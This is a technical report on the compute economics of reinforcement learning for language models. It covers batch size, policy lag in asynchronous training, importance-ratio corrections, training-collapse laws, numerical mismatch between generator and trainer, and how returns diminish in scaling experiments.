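A batch of 8,192 rollouts of 10,000 tokens each contains about 82 million tokens. That is nearly five times the 17 million tokens at which the critical batch size levelled off in Merrill and colleagues' pretraining experiments. The update stage of reinforcement learning can therefore process much more text at once than pretraining can, but not an unlimited amount.

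The formulas assume that all batch sizes eventually reach the same performance and differ only in the resources needed to get there, which leaves out one possible benefit of large batches. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that larger batches improved the policy more slowly at first but levelled off at a higher score, while runs with small batches stopped improving on outside benchmarks early. Its largest mathematics run used 2,048 prompts per update. If this holds more widely, a batch size that looks wasteful for reaching 77% may be the right choice for reaching a score that smaller batches never attain.

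### How rollout length limits the number of updates

A developer could use more chips to update the model more often instead of using larger batches. Rollout length limits this approach, because more frequent updates increase the policy lag of long rollouts.

Suppose the longest rollouts last *D* seconds and the training method accepts a policy lag of at most *K* updates. While one of these rollouts is in progress, the trainer can make only about *K* updates, or the rollout will be too old to use. On average, then:

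**time between updates ≥ D ÷ K**

In one coding run by Chen and colleagues, a straggler took 7,500 seconds, slightly more than two hours. They allowed a lag of up to 16 updates in some of their other runs, while Wei and colleagues allowed four in their command-line experiments. The table also includes rollouts that last a whole day and a hypothetical limit of 64 updates.

| Permitted lag | Updates in four weeks, 7,500-second rollouts | Updates in four weeks, day-long rollouts |
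|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,290 | 112 |
| 16 | 5,161 | 448 |
| 64 | 20,644 | 1,792 |

With a permitted lag of 16, the trainer can make at most one update every 469 seconds. Adding chips does not raise this limit, because a rollout's tokens and the environment's responses have to come in order. Faster memory, shorter answers or quicker environments would allow more frequent updates. Training methods that work with more lag would too, but experiments have to determine how much lag they can handle.

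Whether 5,161 updates is too few depends on the run. DeepSeek-R1-Zero needed about twice as many (10,400) with a batch of 512. Li and colleagues reached their target in 15 updates with a batch of 8,192, and Wei and colleagues' command-line runs stopped after 200. For tasks that take two hours, the limit therefore matters mainly for very long runs or runs with small batches. For tasks that take a day, it could restrict even runs of ordinary length.

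Developers can shorten *D* by cutting off stragglers. If Chen and colleagues had stopped every rollout after 1,500 seconds, the maximum number of updates would have risen fivefold. But the policy would then get no successful attempts longer than that to learn from, and the hardest tasks may require them. Pausing a straggler and resuming it with newer weights avoids discarding the work, but its earlier tokens still come from an old policy.

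### How many rollouts can usefully run at once

The limits on batch size and update frequency together cap the number of rollouts in progress. The following calculation is this report's own, not a published result.

Let the trainer use *B* rollouts per update and let *a* be the acceptance rate, so that the generator has to finish *B* ÷ *a* rollouts per update. If each rollout lasts *D* seconds and an update takes place every *t* seconds, the number in progress at any moment is the rate at which rollouts start multiplied by how long they last:

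rollouts in progress = (*B* ÷ *a*) × (*D* ÷ *t*)

Since *t* cannot be less than *D* ÷ *K*, the duration cancels out:

**rollouts in progress ≤ B × K ÷ a**

Longer rollouts keep chips busy for longer, but they also make the trainer update less often, and the two effects cancel out. For a given permitted lag and acceptance rate, only a larger batch can use more generators, so the critical batch size limits a pooled fleet as well as a single cluster.

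With 8,192 rollouts per update, a permitted lag of 16 and an acceptance rate of 0.4, the cap is about 328,000 rollouts in progress. With DeepSeek-R1-Zero's batch of 512, it would be about 20,000. The earlier 32-billion-weight example reached 5% utilisation with eight rollouts per A100 chip. At eight rollouts per chip, the batch of 8,192 could occupy about 41,000 generator chips and the batch of 512 about 2,600.

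Reaching the cap also requires a fast enough trainer. In the same example, a rollout of 10,000 tokens takes about 320 seconds, so a lag of 16 updates allows one update every 20 seconds. Processing 8,192 such rollouts in 20 seconds would require about 8,400 A100 chips at 30% utilisation, with fast connections between them. The trainer can be much smaller if rollouts spend most of their time waiting for tools or tests, because they then take longer without adding tokens for the trainer to process.

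The derivation assumes that all rollouts take about the same time. If the longest take ten times as long as the average, the cap falls to a tenth of its value, because the longest rollouts determine how often the trainer may update, while the average length determines how many chips are busy. The derivation also assumes that rejected rollouts last as long as accepted ones, that all the chips serve a single policy, and that the trainer uses each rollout as soon as it is complete. Any time a rollout spends in a queue counts toward the permitted lag.

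Critical batch size is a gradual threshold, so a developer with very cheap chips could go beyond it. A batch size of four times B_crit raises the cap on rollouts in progress fourfold and reduces the number of updates by 37.5%, as calculated above. The developer could also deliberately lower the acceptance rate by generating many more rollouts than the trainer needs and keeping the most instructive. The gain depends on how much information a graded rollout can provide.

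### How much information a graded rollout provides

In pretraining, the model receives a correct answer for every token, but in reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong grading, it receives only one result for a whole rollout. That result contains at most one bit of information, the amount in a yes-or-no answer when both are equally likely.

In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, John Schulman and colleagues use this comparison to argue that reinforcement learning with rollouts of thousands of tokens absorbs roughly a thousand times less information per token than supervised training, in which the model learns from fixed text. They tested an implication of the argument with LoRA, a method that keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Their run on the MATH dataset used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each, so it provided at most 320,000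 bits. The smallest form of LoRA, which added 3 million weights to a model of 8 billion, did as well as training the full model.

This result is good evidence that reinforcement learning needs little storage capacity. In the supervised experiments, small LoRA versions fell behind as training continued, which fits the idea that supervised training gave them more information to store. However, the result does not measure how many bits the policy learned, and the supervised and reinforcement learning experiments used different data.

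Oxford philosopher Toby Ord extends this argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). He estimates that a token provides up to 16 bits of information early in pretraining and about 3 bits later, once the model can predict much of the text. A reasoning rollout of more than 10,000 tokens provides at most one bit. For tasks that take people an hour or two, Ord guesses that a model may write a million tokens before it gets that bit, which would make the information per unit of compute about a million times lower than in pretraining.

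Under the same assumption, an update from 8,192 rollouts contains at most 8,192 bits, or one kilobyte, however many chips produced it. With two-hour rollouts and a permitted lag of 16, four weeks would allow 5,161 updates, containing at most about 42 million bits in total, or about 5 megabytes. Pretraining on 10 trillion tokens at 3 bits each would provide about 700,000 times as much information.

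Yet reinforcement learning has produced large gains, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from this puzzle. One response is that the bits matter more than those in average text. Ord accepts this to some extent, because whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth little. The number of bits is also a poor guide to the size of the gain. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rollouts provided at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte, yet its accuracy on AIME rose about fivefold. The pretrained model could already solve some of the problems, and a small amount of information may be enough to make its better approaches more common.

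Ord suspects that the shortage of information instead limits how broadly a model improves. Pretraining improves a model on thousands of subjects at once, whereas reinforcement learning would deepen its abilities mainly on the tasks that developers choose. The bit count does not establish this, because it does not determine how far a skill learned on one task transfers to others. Nor does it explain by itself why returns would diminish. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that training compute must rise 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold rise in compute at the time of use, but a constant shortage of information would multiply the compute needed for all progress by the same factor. The shortage could make progress increasingly compute-intensive only if the information per token fell during training, for example because rollouts got longer.

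Denser rewards could provide more information. An environment can give partial credit, such as the share of tests a program passes, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from such a score. A critic can estimate which steps improved the chances of success, so the trainer need not spread one reward evenly over the whole rollout. In Wei and colleagues' command-line experiments, PPO with 128 rollouts per update matched GRPO with 512 and took about a quarter of the GPU time. Their critic also had information beyond the reward, because it could see the tests and the desired final state, which the policy could not.

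At 2,048 rollouts per update, the critic's advantage disappeared, and GRPO performed equally well with 18 to 29% less compute. The critic thus removed some of the need for more rollouts by making better use of each one. Developers with few chips have the most to gain from a critic, since those with many cheap chips for generation can average out the noise with more rollouts.

Harder tasks are a less reliable remedy. They may justify larger batches, as the game experiments suggested, but they also make success rarer. If the policy succeeds with probability *p*, the average information per rollout is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*), which approaches zero as *p* does. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) derives a related factor, √(*p*(1 − *p*)), in the length of the GRPO gradient, which also depends on other factors that vary with the problem and the model.

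| Success rate | Average bits per rollout | √(*p*(1 − *p*)) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.03 |

A success on a one-in-a-hundred problem provides 6.6 bits, but takes a hundred rollouts on average to generate. Scattered chips suit this search well if successes do occur. On problems the initial model rarely or never solved in 16 attempts, Cheng and colleagues found that the best number of rollouts per problem levelled off sooner than on easier ones. Very large groups of rollouts used much of their compute on problems that still gave no signal, and smaller groups with more frequent updates did better. On problems the model had failed 128 times out of 128, larger groups helped it solve a wider range but lowered its average score.

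## Experiments on training with rollouts from older versions of the model

If a training method tolerates more policy lag, more rollouts can be in progress at once, so more chips can generate them. Experimental results differ widely on how much lag is harmful. Some small models collapsed within 32 updates when the generator received new weights every eight updates, while another training method still improved its model at a lag of 64.

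Most developers of large open models already train on rollouts from older versions of the model. They use asynchronous training, which runs generation and training at the same time instead of making each wait for the other. *Is Frontier Asynchronous RL Solved?* surveys eight open-weight models, including GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, and finds reported throughput gains of two to three times.

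### Why old rollouts mislead the trainer

The update calculation assumes that the current policy generated the rollouts, so that each kind of answer appears as often as that policy would produce it. Suppose an older policy solved a geometry problem with algebra half the time and a diagram the other half, while the current policy uses algebra 80% of the time. In a batch of the older policy's rollouts, diagram solutions would have too much influence on the update relative to algebra solutions.

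The usual remedy is to multiply each rollout's contribution by an importance ratio:

**importance ratio = probability under the current policy ÷ probability under the policy that wrote it**

In the example, each algebra rollout gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6 and each diagram rollout gets 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. On average, this weighting gives the same gradient as fresh rollouts, as long as the old policy could have written anything the current policy might write.

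A rollout's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, so its ratio is a product of thousands of small ratios. Even when each is close to 1, the product can be enormous or almost zero. A few rollouts then dominate the batch. This lowers the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted rollouts that would give an equally precise average. If the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with standard deviation *s*, a batch of rollouts that are each *L* tokens long has an effective sample size of about e^(−*s*²*L*) times the actual number of rollouts.

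| Typical change in a token's probability | Effective share, 1,000 tokens | Effective share, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% |
| 2% | 67% | 1.8% |
| 3% | 41% | 0.01% |

If the probability of each token typically changes by 2% and rollouts are 10,000 tokens long, a batch of 2,048 rollouts has an effective sample size of about 37. The method in *Stable Asynchrony* lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls, so that unreliable batches change the weights less. On long tasks with many turns, it matched the performance of synchronous training and cut training time by a factor of 2.5.

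GRPO and most related methods avoid the product by giving each token its own ratio. This is much more stable, but it corrects only part of the error. A token's ratio accounts for how likely the current policy is to write that token after the preceding text, but not for how likely the policy is to write the preceding text.

### What clipping does

Clipping limits the effect of extreme ratios, so that old data can't keep pushing a token's probability further in the direction it has already moved. For each token, GRPO computes the advantage times the ratio and the advantage times the ratio confined to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, and uses the smaller product. With that range, a token from a good rollout stops contributing to the gradient once the current policy makes it more than 1.2 times as likely as the older policy did, and a token from a bad rollout stops once its ratio falls below 0.8.

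Clipping does not cap every large ratio. The objective uses the smaller of the clipped and unclipped results, so if a token from a bad rollout has become five times as likely, the unclipped result is used and the token counts five times as much. Clipping also discards information, and more tokens fall outside the clipping range as lag grows.

A further problem is that the range is centred on the policy that wrote the rollout. If that policy is eight steps old, clipping holds the model close to weights it has already improved on. Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AREAL*, addressed this by splitting the ratio in two:

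**weight of a token = (recent policy ÷ generating policy) × clipped (current policy ÷ recent policy)**

The first factor corrects for the rollout's age, and the second limits how far one training step moves the model. The recent policy uses the weights from just before the step, so the trainer has to compute each token's probability once more.

### Changing the weights in the middle of a rollout

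In the examples so far, each rollout is generated entirely with one set of weights. With in-flight weight updates, the generator pauses, loads new weights and continues the same rollout, so the first tokens may come from weights that are ten updates old and the last from weights that are nearly new. This reduces the average lag, but the limit that rollout length places on the number of updates still applies to the first tokens.

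Fu and colleagues prove that such a mixed rollout is equivalent to one from a single combined policy, so the importance ratios remain valid if the generator records each token's probability when it writes the token. Still, no single version of the model would have written the whole rollout this way, because newer weights continue reasoning that older weights began.

Piché and colleagues' system, PipelineRL, used in-flight updates to train a model for long mathematical reasoning. With 128 H100 chips, the model learned about twice as fast as with conventional training. The Allen Institute for AI adopted the technique for its open model Olmo 3 and reported up to four times the throughput. In AREAL, interrupting rollouts raised generation throughput by 12% for a model with 1.5 billion weights and 17% for one with 7 billion, compared with waiting for the longest rollout to finish. The generator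 has to recompute the KV cache after each interruption, which reduces the gain.

*DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the Chinese company Meituan that keeps several versions of the policy running at once and finishes each rollout under the version that started it. As an old version runs out of rollouts, the system moves its chips to newer versions and copies the caches of unfinished rollouts elsewhere. On 128 GPUs, the system trained a model with 32 billion weights at 2.12 times the throughput of synchronous training and 1.11 times that of a system that interrupted rollouts and resumed them with new weights.

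Hu and colleagues also compared learning over 100 steps, with a maximum lag of three for both DORA and the interrupting system. DORA's average reward closely followed that of synchronous training, while the interrupting system ended lower. A simpler system whose rollouts were only one step old also ended lower, which suggests that something other than lag affected the results. The comparison is weak evidence against in-flight updates because it used rewards on the training tasks rather than test scores, and because Hu and colleagues built all the systems themselves. AREAL also matched the test scores of synchronous training while using in-flight updates, which weakens the case against them further.

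DORA's way of moving unfinished rollouts suits a single data centre better than scattered chips, because the caches it copies often take up tens of gigabytes. A remote site could more easily finish its rollouts on the old weights or load the new weights when they arrive.

### How much speed a small lag buys

AREAL provides the clearest measurements of both speed and accuracy. Fu and colleagues trained models that DeepSeek had already taught to reason by distillation, using three quarters of the GPUs for generation. Compared with synchronous training, the time for a model with 1.5 billion weights fell from 41.0 to 14.8 hours, a 2.8-fold speedup, and its score on AIME 2024 was 42.2% rather than 42.0%. For a model with 32 billion weights trained on code, time fell from 51.1 to 31.1 hours, a 1.6-fold speedup, and scores were 61.0% and 61.2% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

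They then varied the maximum lag for the smallest model, with and without the split ratio:

| Maximum lag, in training steps | Training throughput, thousand tokens per second | AIME 2024, ordinary PPO | AIME 2024, split ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 129 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| 1 | 269 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 357 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 357 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 372 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 382 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
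| No limit | 397 | 34.0 | 36.9 |

Almost all the speedup came from the first two steps of lag. Raising the limit from two steps to eight added only 4%, because the GPUs were already busy. A developer with one cluster and rollouts of this length therefore has little reason to allow much more than two steps. Larger lags become useful when rollouts take hours or when slow networks delay the delivery of new weights.

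Ordinary PPO lost accuracy at lags of two or more, while the split ratio preserved it to within about a point up to a lag of eight. Ordinary PPO's very low score at a lag of four, below its scores at eight and sixteen, shows how erratic unstable runs can be. A one-point difference on AIME means little because the competition has only 30 problems, although Fu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at each. They count lag in training steps, each of which contains several updates, so a lag of eight in AREAL is longer than a lag of eight in experiments that count single updates.

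### When training collapses

In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied training on older rollouts without special corrections. They used GRPO with its usual clipping and sent new weights to the generator every *S* updates, so the lag grew from zero to *S* − 1 and then returned to zero. They kept the learning rate, η, constant within each run.

By collapse they mean a sudden, severe drop in the average reward of the training rollouts. Accuracy on separate test problems served as a check. They call a run stable if no collapse occurred while it lasted. The main experiments trained Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights on 7,500 mathematics problems, with 2,048 rollouts per update and answers of up to 4,096 tokens. Both models gave the same results:

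| Learning rate | New weights every 8 updates | Every 16 updates | Every 32 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | Collapse at 32 | Collapse at 32 | Collapse at 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Collapse at 64 | Collapse at 64 | Collapse at 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Stable | Collapse at 160 | Collapse at 160 |
| 10⁻⁷ | Stable | Stable | Collapse at 320 |

Two rules fit this table. The first concerns whether a run collapses:

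**a run is stable if *S* × η stays below a threshold**

In the main experiments, every run was stable when the product of the learning rate and the number of updates between weight deliveries was 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less, and every run collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. Further runs narrowed the gap between these values. With new weights delivered every 32 updates and a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸, a product of 2.56 × 10⁻⁶, the larger Llama model trained for about 1,400 updates without collapsing. Doubling the interval between deliveries therefore requires roughly halving the learning rate to keep training stable.

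The second rule concerns when an unstable run collapses:

**updates before collapse × η ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻⁵**

This rule does not include the interval *S*. Once a run is above the threshold, more lag does not make it collapse sooner, and a lower learning rate only delays the collapse unless it brings the run back below the threshold. In the runs with the larger Llama model, rewards could rise at first and then fall, so early progress does not show that a run is stable.

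#### A possible mechanism

Song and colleagues explain the first rule by how much the weights can change between deliveries, which is roughly proportional to *S* × η. They prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, the error in the update grows at most in proportion to this change.

Whether an error causes a collapse depends on its direction as well as its size. An error that pushes the weights further in the direction they just moved makes the next error larger. In a simplified version of GRPO with very large groups, this feedback occurs on problems the policy solves less than half the time and reverses on easier problems. This particular effect disappears in groups of two or three rollouts.

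The second rule would then follow from the optimiser, the program that turns gradients into updates. Song and colleagues used one that takes steps whose size depends mostly on the learning rate and much less on the size of the gradient. Once the weights start drifting in one direction, they move at a speed roughly proportional to the learning rate, and after a fixed total distance they leave the region where old rollouts are a useful guide. The collapse times fit this account but do not prove it. Testing it properly would require comparing gradients from old and fresh rollouts at the same weights, which Song and colleagues propose but did not do.

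The direction of successive gradients may also warn of collapse. In stable runs, successive gradients soon became almost unrelated, while in many collapsing runs they kept pointing in similar directions. Gradient alignment control (GAC), a method from 2026, uses this signal and reduces the part of the update that keeps repeating. But in Song and colleagues' experiments, runs just beyond the threshold looked stable at first, and their gradients aligned again only shortly before the reward fell, so a method that intervenes only after detecting this alignment may have little time to prevent the collapse.

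#### How far the tests reach

An experiment with Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, supports the timing rule but not the whole law. With new weights every 16 updates, the model collapsed after 64, 128 and 320 updates at the three higher learning rates, so the product in the second rule was 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ each time, twice that of the Llama models. Song and colleagues did not vary *S* for this model. They also used different training problems, so the cause of the difference is uncertain.

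The exact agreement between collapse times is partly due to rounding. A collapse shows up in the reward only when the generator switches to a new version of the weights, so every recorded time is a multiple of *S*. The Llama results are compatible with any value from just above 2.88 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The runs with new weights every 32 updates gave the same recorded times when repeated with two more random seeds, so the pattern is probably not due to chance.

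If the law holds more widely, it greatly reduces the value of tolerating more lag. Rollout length *D* and permitted lag *K* limit the time between updates to at least *D* ÷ *K*, while the law limits the learning rate to about *c* ÷ *K*, where *c* is the stability threshold. Dividing one by the other gives the most learning rate that a run can use per second:

**learning rate per second ≤ *c* ÷ *D***

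Doubling the permitted lag allows twice as many updates, but each may move the weights only half as far, so more chips could be busy without the model learning any faster. This assumes that progress depends on the sum of the learning rates, and it applies only once the law restricts the learning rate. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a threshold of 2.56 × 10⁻⁶ would allow new weights every two or three updates, though Song and colleagues tested no interval below eight. Whether corrections can raise the threshold therefore matters a great deal for pooled chips.

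### Numerical mismatch between generator and trainer

Even without lag, when the trainer and generator have identical weights, their probabilities can differ slightly because they usually run different software. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch*, trace this to the trainer processing tokens in batches while the generator processes them one by one. Computers round numbers after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total.

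The importance ratio for a token therefore has two parts:

**full ratio = (trainer, new weights ÷ trainer, old weights) × (trainer, old weights ÷ generator, old weights)**

The first part comes from lag and the second from numerical mismatch. With synchronous training and one update per batch, only the first part equals 1. Yao, Liu and colleagues pointed this out in 2025 and showed that correcting for the mismatch improved training of a model with 32 billion weights. Many open-source training programs soon adopted their correction, which uses an importance ratio with an upper limit.

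The mismatch between generator and trainer can destabilize training on its own. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) relays a report from the company Fireworks about training GLM-5.2. With the usual software, clipping discarded about 45% of the tokens, and the reward collapsed around step 20. When the generator and trainer matched bit for bit, clipping discarded no tokens, and training remained stable.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL*, found that the part of the importance ratio due to lag changes smoothly, so the ratio can correct for lag without clipping. The part due to mismatch fluctuates, and its effects persist despite the correction. Their method, REINFORCE Zero, therefore makes the generator and trainer compute identical probabilities for identical weights, then uses the full importance ratio without clipping it or rejecting samples.

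Training remained stable for 20,000 updates. The method also worked at lags of 2 and 8 on mathematics and 64 on tool-use tasks, and it reached 2.40 times the throughput of synchronous training. These results may come from different runs. The synchronous baseline also used the matched software, which can be slower. In related work on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, exact agreement reduced generation throughput by 8.7%, so the advantage over the fastest synchronous system would be somewhat smaller than 2.40 times.

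In *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, Ryabinin (2026) considers complete agreement impractical because it would slow generation too much. The 8.7% figure suggests that the slowdown can be modest, at least for one model after careful engineering. Instead of requiring complete agreement, Ryabinin subtracts the persistent part of the error, which otherwise accumulates from update to update. In tests on models with 0.6 billion to 30 billion weights, this subtraction worked at least as well as importance ratios when the generator used less precise numbers, and its advantage grew with the mismatch. In experiments with lag, combining both corrections worked better than importance ratios alone.

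This alternative may suit scattered chips better. Requiring several makes of chip to produce the same bits as the trainer is stricter than requiring agreement within one make. Older or cheaper chips may also have to store weights in less precise formats to fit the model into memory.

### Whether REINFORCE Zero contradicts the collapse law

The two results are compatible, because Song and colleagues studied GRPO with only its usual clipping to correct for lag, while REINFORCE Zero applies a full correction to each token. Song and colleagues' analysis gives a reason to expect this difference, since it shows that old rollouts cause no error on average in an idealised case with one importance ratio for the whole rollout, no clipping, and advantages that do not depend on the old policy.

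Numerical mismatch may also have contributed to the collapses. Song and colleagues generated rollouts with one program and trained with another, and they did not report making their numerical results agree. But mismatch alone cannot easily explain the collapses. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, runs with the same software were stable when the rollout program received new weights every 8 updates and collapsed when it received them every 16. The interval must therefore have mattered, even if mismatch made the models more sensitive to it.

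A long stable run does not by itself contradict the law either, because a low enough learning rate would keep any lag below the threshold. For a lag of 64, the Llama threshold implies a learning rate of roughly 2 to 4 × 10⁻⁸, depending on whether 64 is the average or maximum lag. If REINFORCE Zero used a much higher rate, the correction raised the threshold, but the law already predicts stability at lower rates. The threshold comes from different models and tasks, so even this comparison would be rough.

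REINFORCE Zero makes two changes together, matching software and the full importance ratio. Repeating Song and colleagues' grid of intervals and learning rates with neither change, each one alone, and both would separate their effects. Until someone does this, the collapse law is best read as describing a common method with weak corrections. Better methods can probably tolerate more lag at a given learning rate, but how much more is still uncertain.

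### Larger models and longer tasks

The studies that compare accuracy at different lags, or against synchronous training, mostly use models small enough to train many times. AREAL's largest model had 32 billion weights and trained for 60 steps, and its detailed comparison of lags used a model with only 1.5 billion weights. DORA's comparison of rewards covered 100 steps. The collapse experiments reached 8 billion weights and about 1,400 updates, all on mathematics problems with short answers. None of these experiments ran long enough to detect a slow decline that appears only after several thousand updates.

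Much larger models have been trained asynchronously. Hu and colleagues used DORA on 4,096 chips to train a mixture-of-experts model with 560 billion weights, and generation ran 3.6 to 6.2 times as fast as in their synchronous system. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on one customer-service benchmark from 47.6% to 99.3%. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for a model with 3 trillion weights on a cluster of 10,000 chips. These runs show that asynchronous training works at scale, but not how much better the same model would have become with fresh rollouts. Hu and colleagues did not run all the alternatives at the size of their model because of the cost.

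Tasks that last many hours have been tested least, although a large permitted lag would help them most. The tool-use result at a lag of 64 is encouraging, but the number of updates is only one measure of a rollout's age. Those 64 updates can leave the policy almost unchanged at a low learning rate or change it greatly at a high one. Developers who want to know how many distant chips they can use therefore have to test lag and learning rate together, on rollouts as long as the ones they plan to train on.

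## Experiments on whether more reinforcement learning keeps raising capability

Tolerating more lag lets a developer use more chips, but the extra rollouts are worth generating only if the model keeps improving. In the longest controlled runs on language models, performance followed a predictable curve and then levelled off. The level it reached depended on the training method, the batch size, the length of the outputs and the pretrained model.

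### How returns diminished in the ScaleRL experiments

The most detailed evidence comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Researchers from Meta and several universities used more than 400,000 hours of Nvidia GB200 chip time, mostly to compare ways of training a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics. They set aside 1,000 of about 53,000 problems for testing and, every 100 updates, had the model try each one 16 times to measure how often it succeeded. A standard run used 64 chips for generation and 16 for training. The team combined the methods that worked best into a recipe named ScaleRL, which lets the chips generating answers use weights that are up to eight updates old.

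The pass rate *R* followed an S-shaped curve as the compute *C* grew:

**R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)**

Here *R*₀ is the pass rate at the start, and *A* is the ceiling that the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. *B* and C_mid affect how soon the model approaches the ceiling, but not how high the ceiling is.

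| Run | Ceiling *A* | Steepness *B* | C_mid, in chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 8 billion weights, 768 rollouts per update, 14,000 tokens | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Batch of 512 | 0.605 | 1.77 | 2,818 |
| Batch of 2,048 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Outputs of up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Llama 4 Scout, with 17 billion active weights | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

The largest batch was probably 2,048 rollouts. The team once calls it 2,048 prompts, but it also describes its larger batches as 2.5 times the standard size, which makes rollouts more likely. Three repetitions of the standard run suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 for the ceiling. The difference in ceiling between batches of 512 and 768 is therefore negligible, while the higher ceilings in the last three rows are probably real.

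To see what the parameters mean, assume that the model starts with a pass rate of 30%. The formula then gives these values for two batch sizes:

| Chip-hours | Batch of 768 | Batch of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 54.4% | 37.2% |
| 20,000 | 60.4% | 55.4% |
| 50,000 | 60.9% | 62.1% |
| 100,000 | 61.0% | 63.7% |
| Unlimited | 61.0% | 64.5% |

A developer who planned to stop at 20,000 chip-hours would choose the smaller batch, and one who could use 100,000 would choose the larger. With the larger batch, the second 50,000 chip-hours add only 1.6 percentage points, and any compute beyond that could add at most 0.8 more. Additional chips would then be of almost no use unless the developer changed something that raises the ceiling.

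### How well early results predicted later ones

The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of its longest run and used it to predict the results of the next 50,000. For Scout, it predicted the results up to 45,000 chip-hours from the first 16,000. It also predicted the results of 16,000-chip-hour runs from their first 8,000. All of these predictions closely matched the later measurements.

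These tests were easier than they sound because, according to the fitted parameters, the models had already made 90 to 93% of their total gain when the predictions began. The shape of the curve still mattered. When the team fitted a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, to the first half of the longest run, it implied a ceiling of 100%, compared with 64.5% for the S-curve.

Predicting the ceiling from a much earlier point would be more useful but much harder. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, point out that the curve shows a ceiling only if the run is long enough to approach it. Most of their runs stopped earlier, so they fitted a straight line in which each tenfold increase in compute raises performance by the same amount. A developer who sees only this part of the curve cannot tell whether the line will continue for another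 tenfold or thousandfold increase in compute.

The curve also applies only to stable recipes. A run based on DeepSeek's version of GRPO became unstable after about 6,000 chip-hours, as more rollouts reached the length limit before finishing. Once 10 to 15% of rollouts were cut off this way in runs with batches of 768, performance usually fell and did not recover.

### Which choices raised the ceiling

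The loss function, which turns rewards into a direction for the update, made a large difference in the early comparisons. The team raised the ceiling by replacing a clipped loss similar to GRPO's with CISPO, which caps the importance ratio but lets every token contribute to the update. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, where small mismatches between generator and trainer do the most harm, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

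Other choices mainly changed how efficiently training used compute. In-flight weight updates let the model reach a similar ceiling with less compute, and the methods for averaging the loss and scaling the advantages also mostly affected efficiency. With the total batch fixed, changing the group size from 8 to 32 rollouts hardly changed the curve.

The distinction is not sharp. When the researchers reversed one choice at a time in the finished recipe, nearly all versions reached about the same ceiling, including the one with the older loss function. Several of the choices may solve the same problem, so any one of them can be dropped if the others are in place. For Scout, however, the more precise arithmetic still helped.

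Larger batches and longer outputs give separate generator chips more work. Both raised the performance ceiling by 3.5 points, but they also quadrupled the compute needed to get halfway to it. Model size had the largest effect. Scout, the larger model, surpassed the smaller model's final performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. That advantage comes from pretraining a larger model, so a developer cannot get it from rollouts.

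Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025) notes that the main experiments used a single set of mathematics problems and did not test how to choose the best pretrained model for a given budget. The curves are therefore a good way to compare training methods on one model, but they do not yet help developers decide how large a model to build, as pretraining's scaling laws do.

### Follow-ups in games and agent tasks

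In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used small training runs in two video games to predict good settings at ten times the compute and performance at up to a hundred times. They measured performance by how often one agent outscored another, because raw scores did not rise smoothly. For each hundredfold increase in compute, the best batch size grew roughly sixfold in one game and threefold in the other. This favours pooled generation, because a larger budget can use more rollouts per update.

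Their networks were small and did not process language. In the game Craftax, the best model size also did not grow steadily with compute. Zheng and colleagues linked this to interference, in which progress on one part of a task slows learning on another, and concluded that some environments may have no scaling law.

For language-model agents, the kind of extra data matters as much as the amount. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, separately varied the number of environments, the number of tasks and the number of rollouts for each task in its environment. They measured error as the negative logarithm of the success rate and fitted a power law to each. For a model with 8 billion weights that solved mathematics problems with a code interpreter, the fits imply the following:

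| Tenfold increase in | Exponent | Cut in the error that this increase can reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 61% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 45% |
| Rollouts per task and environment | 0.11 | 22% |

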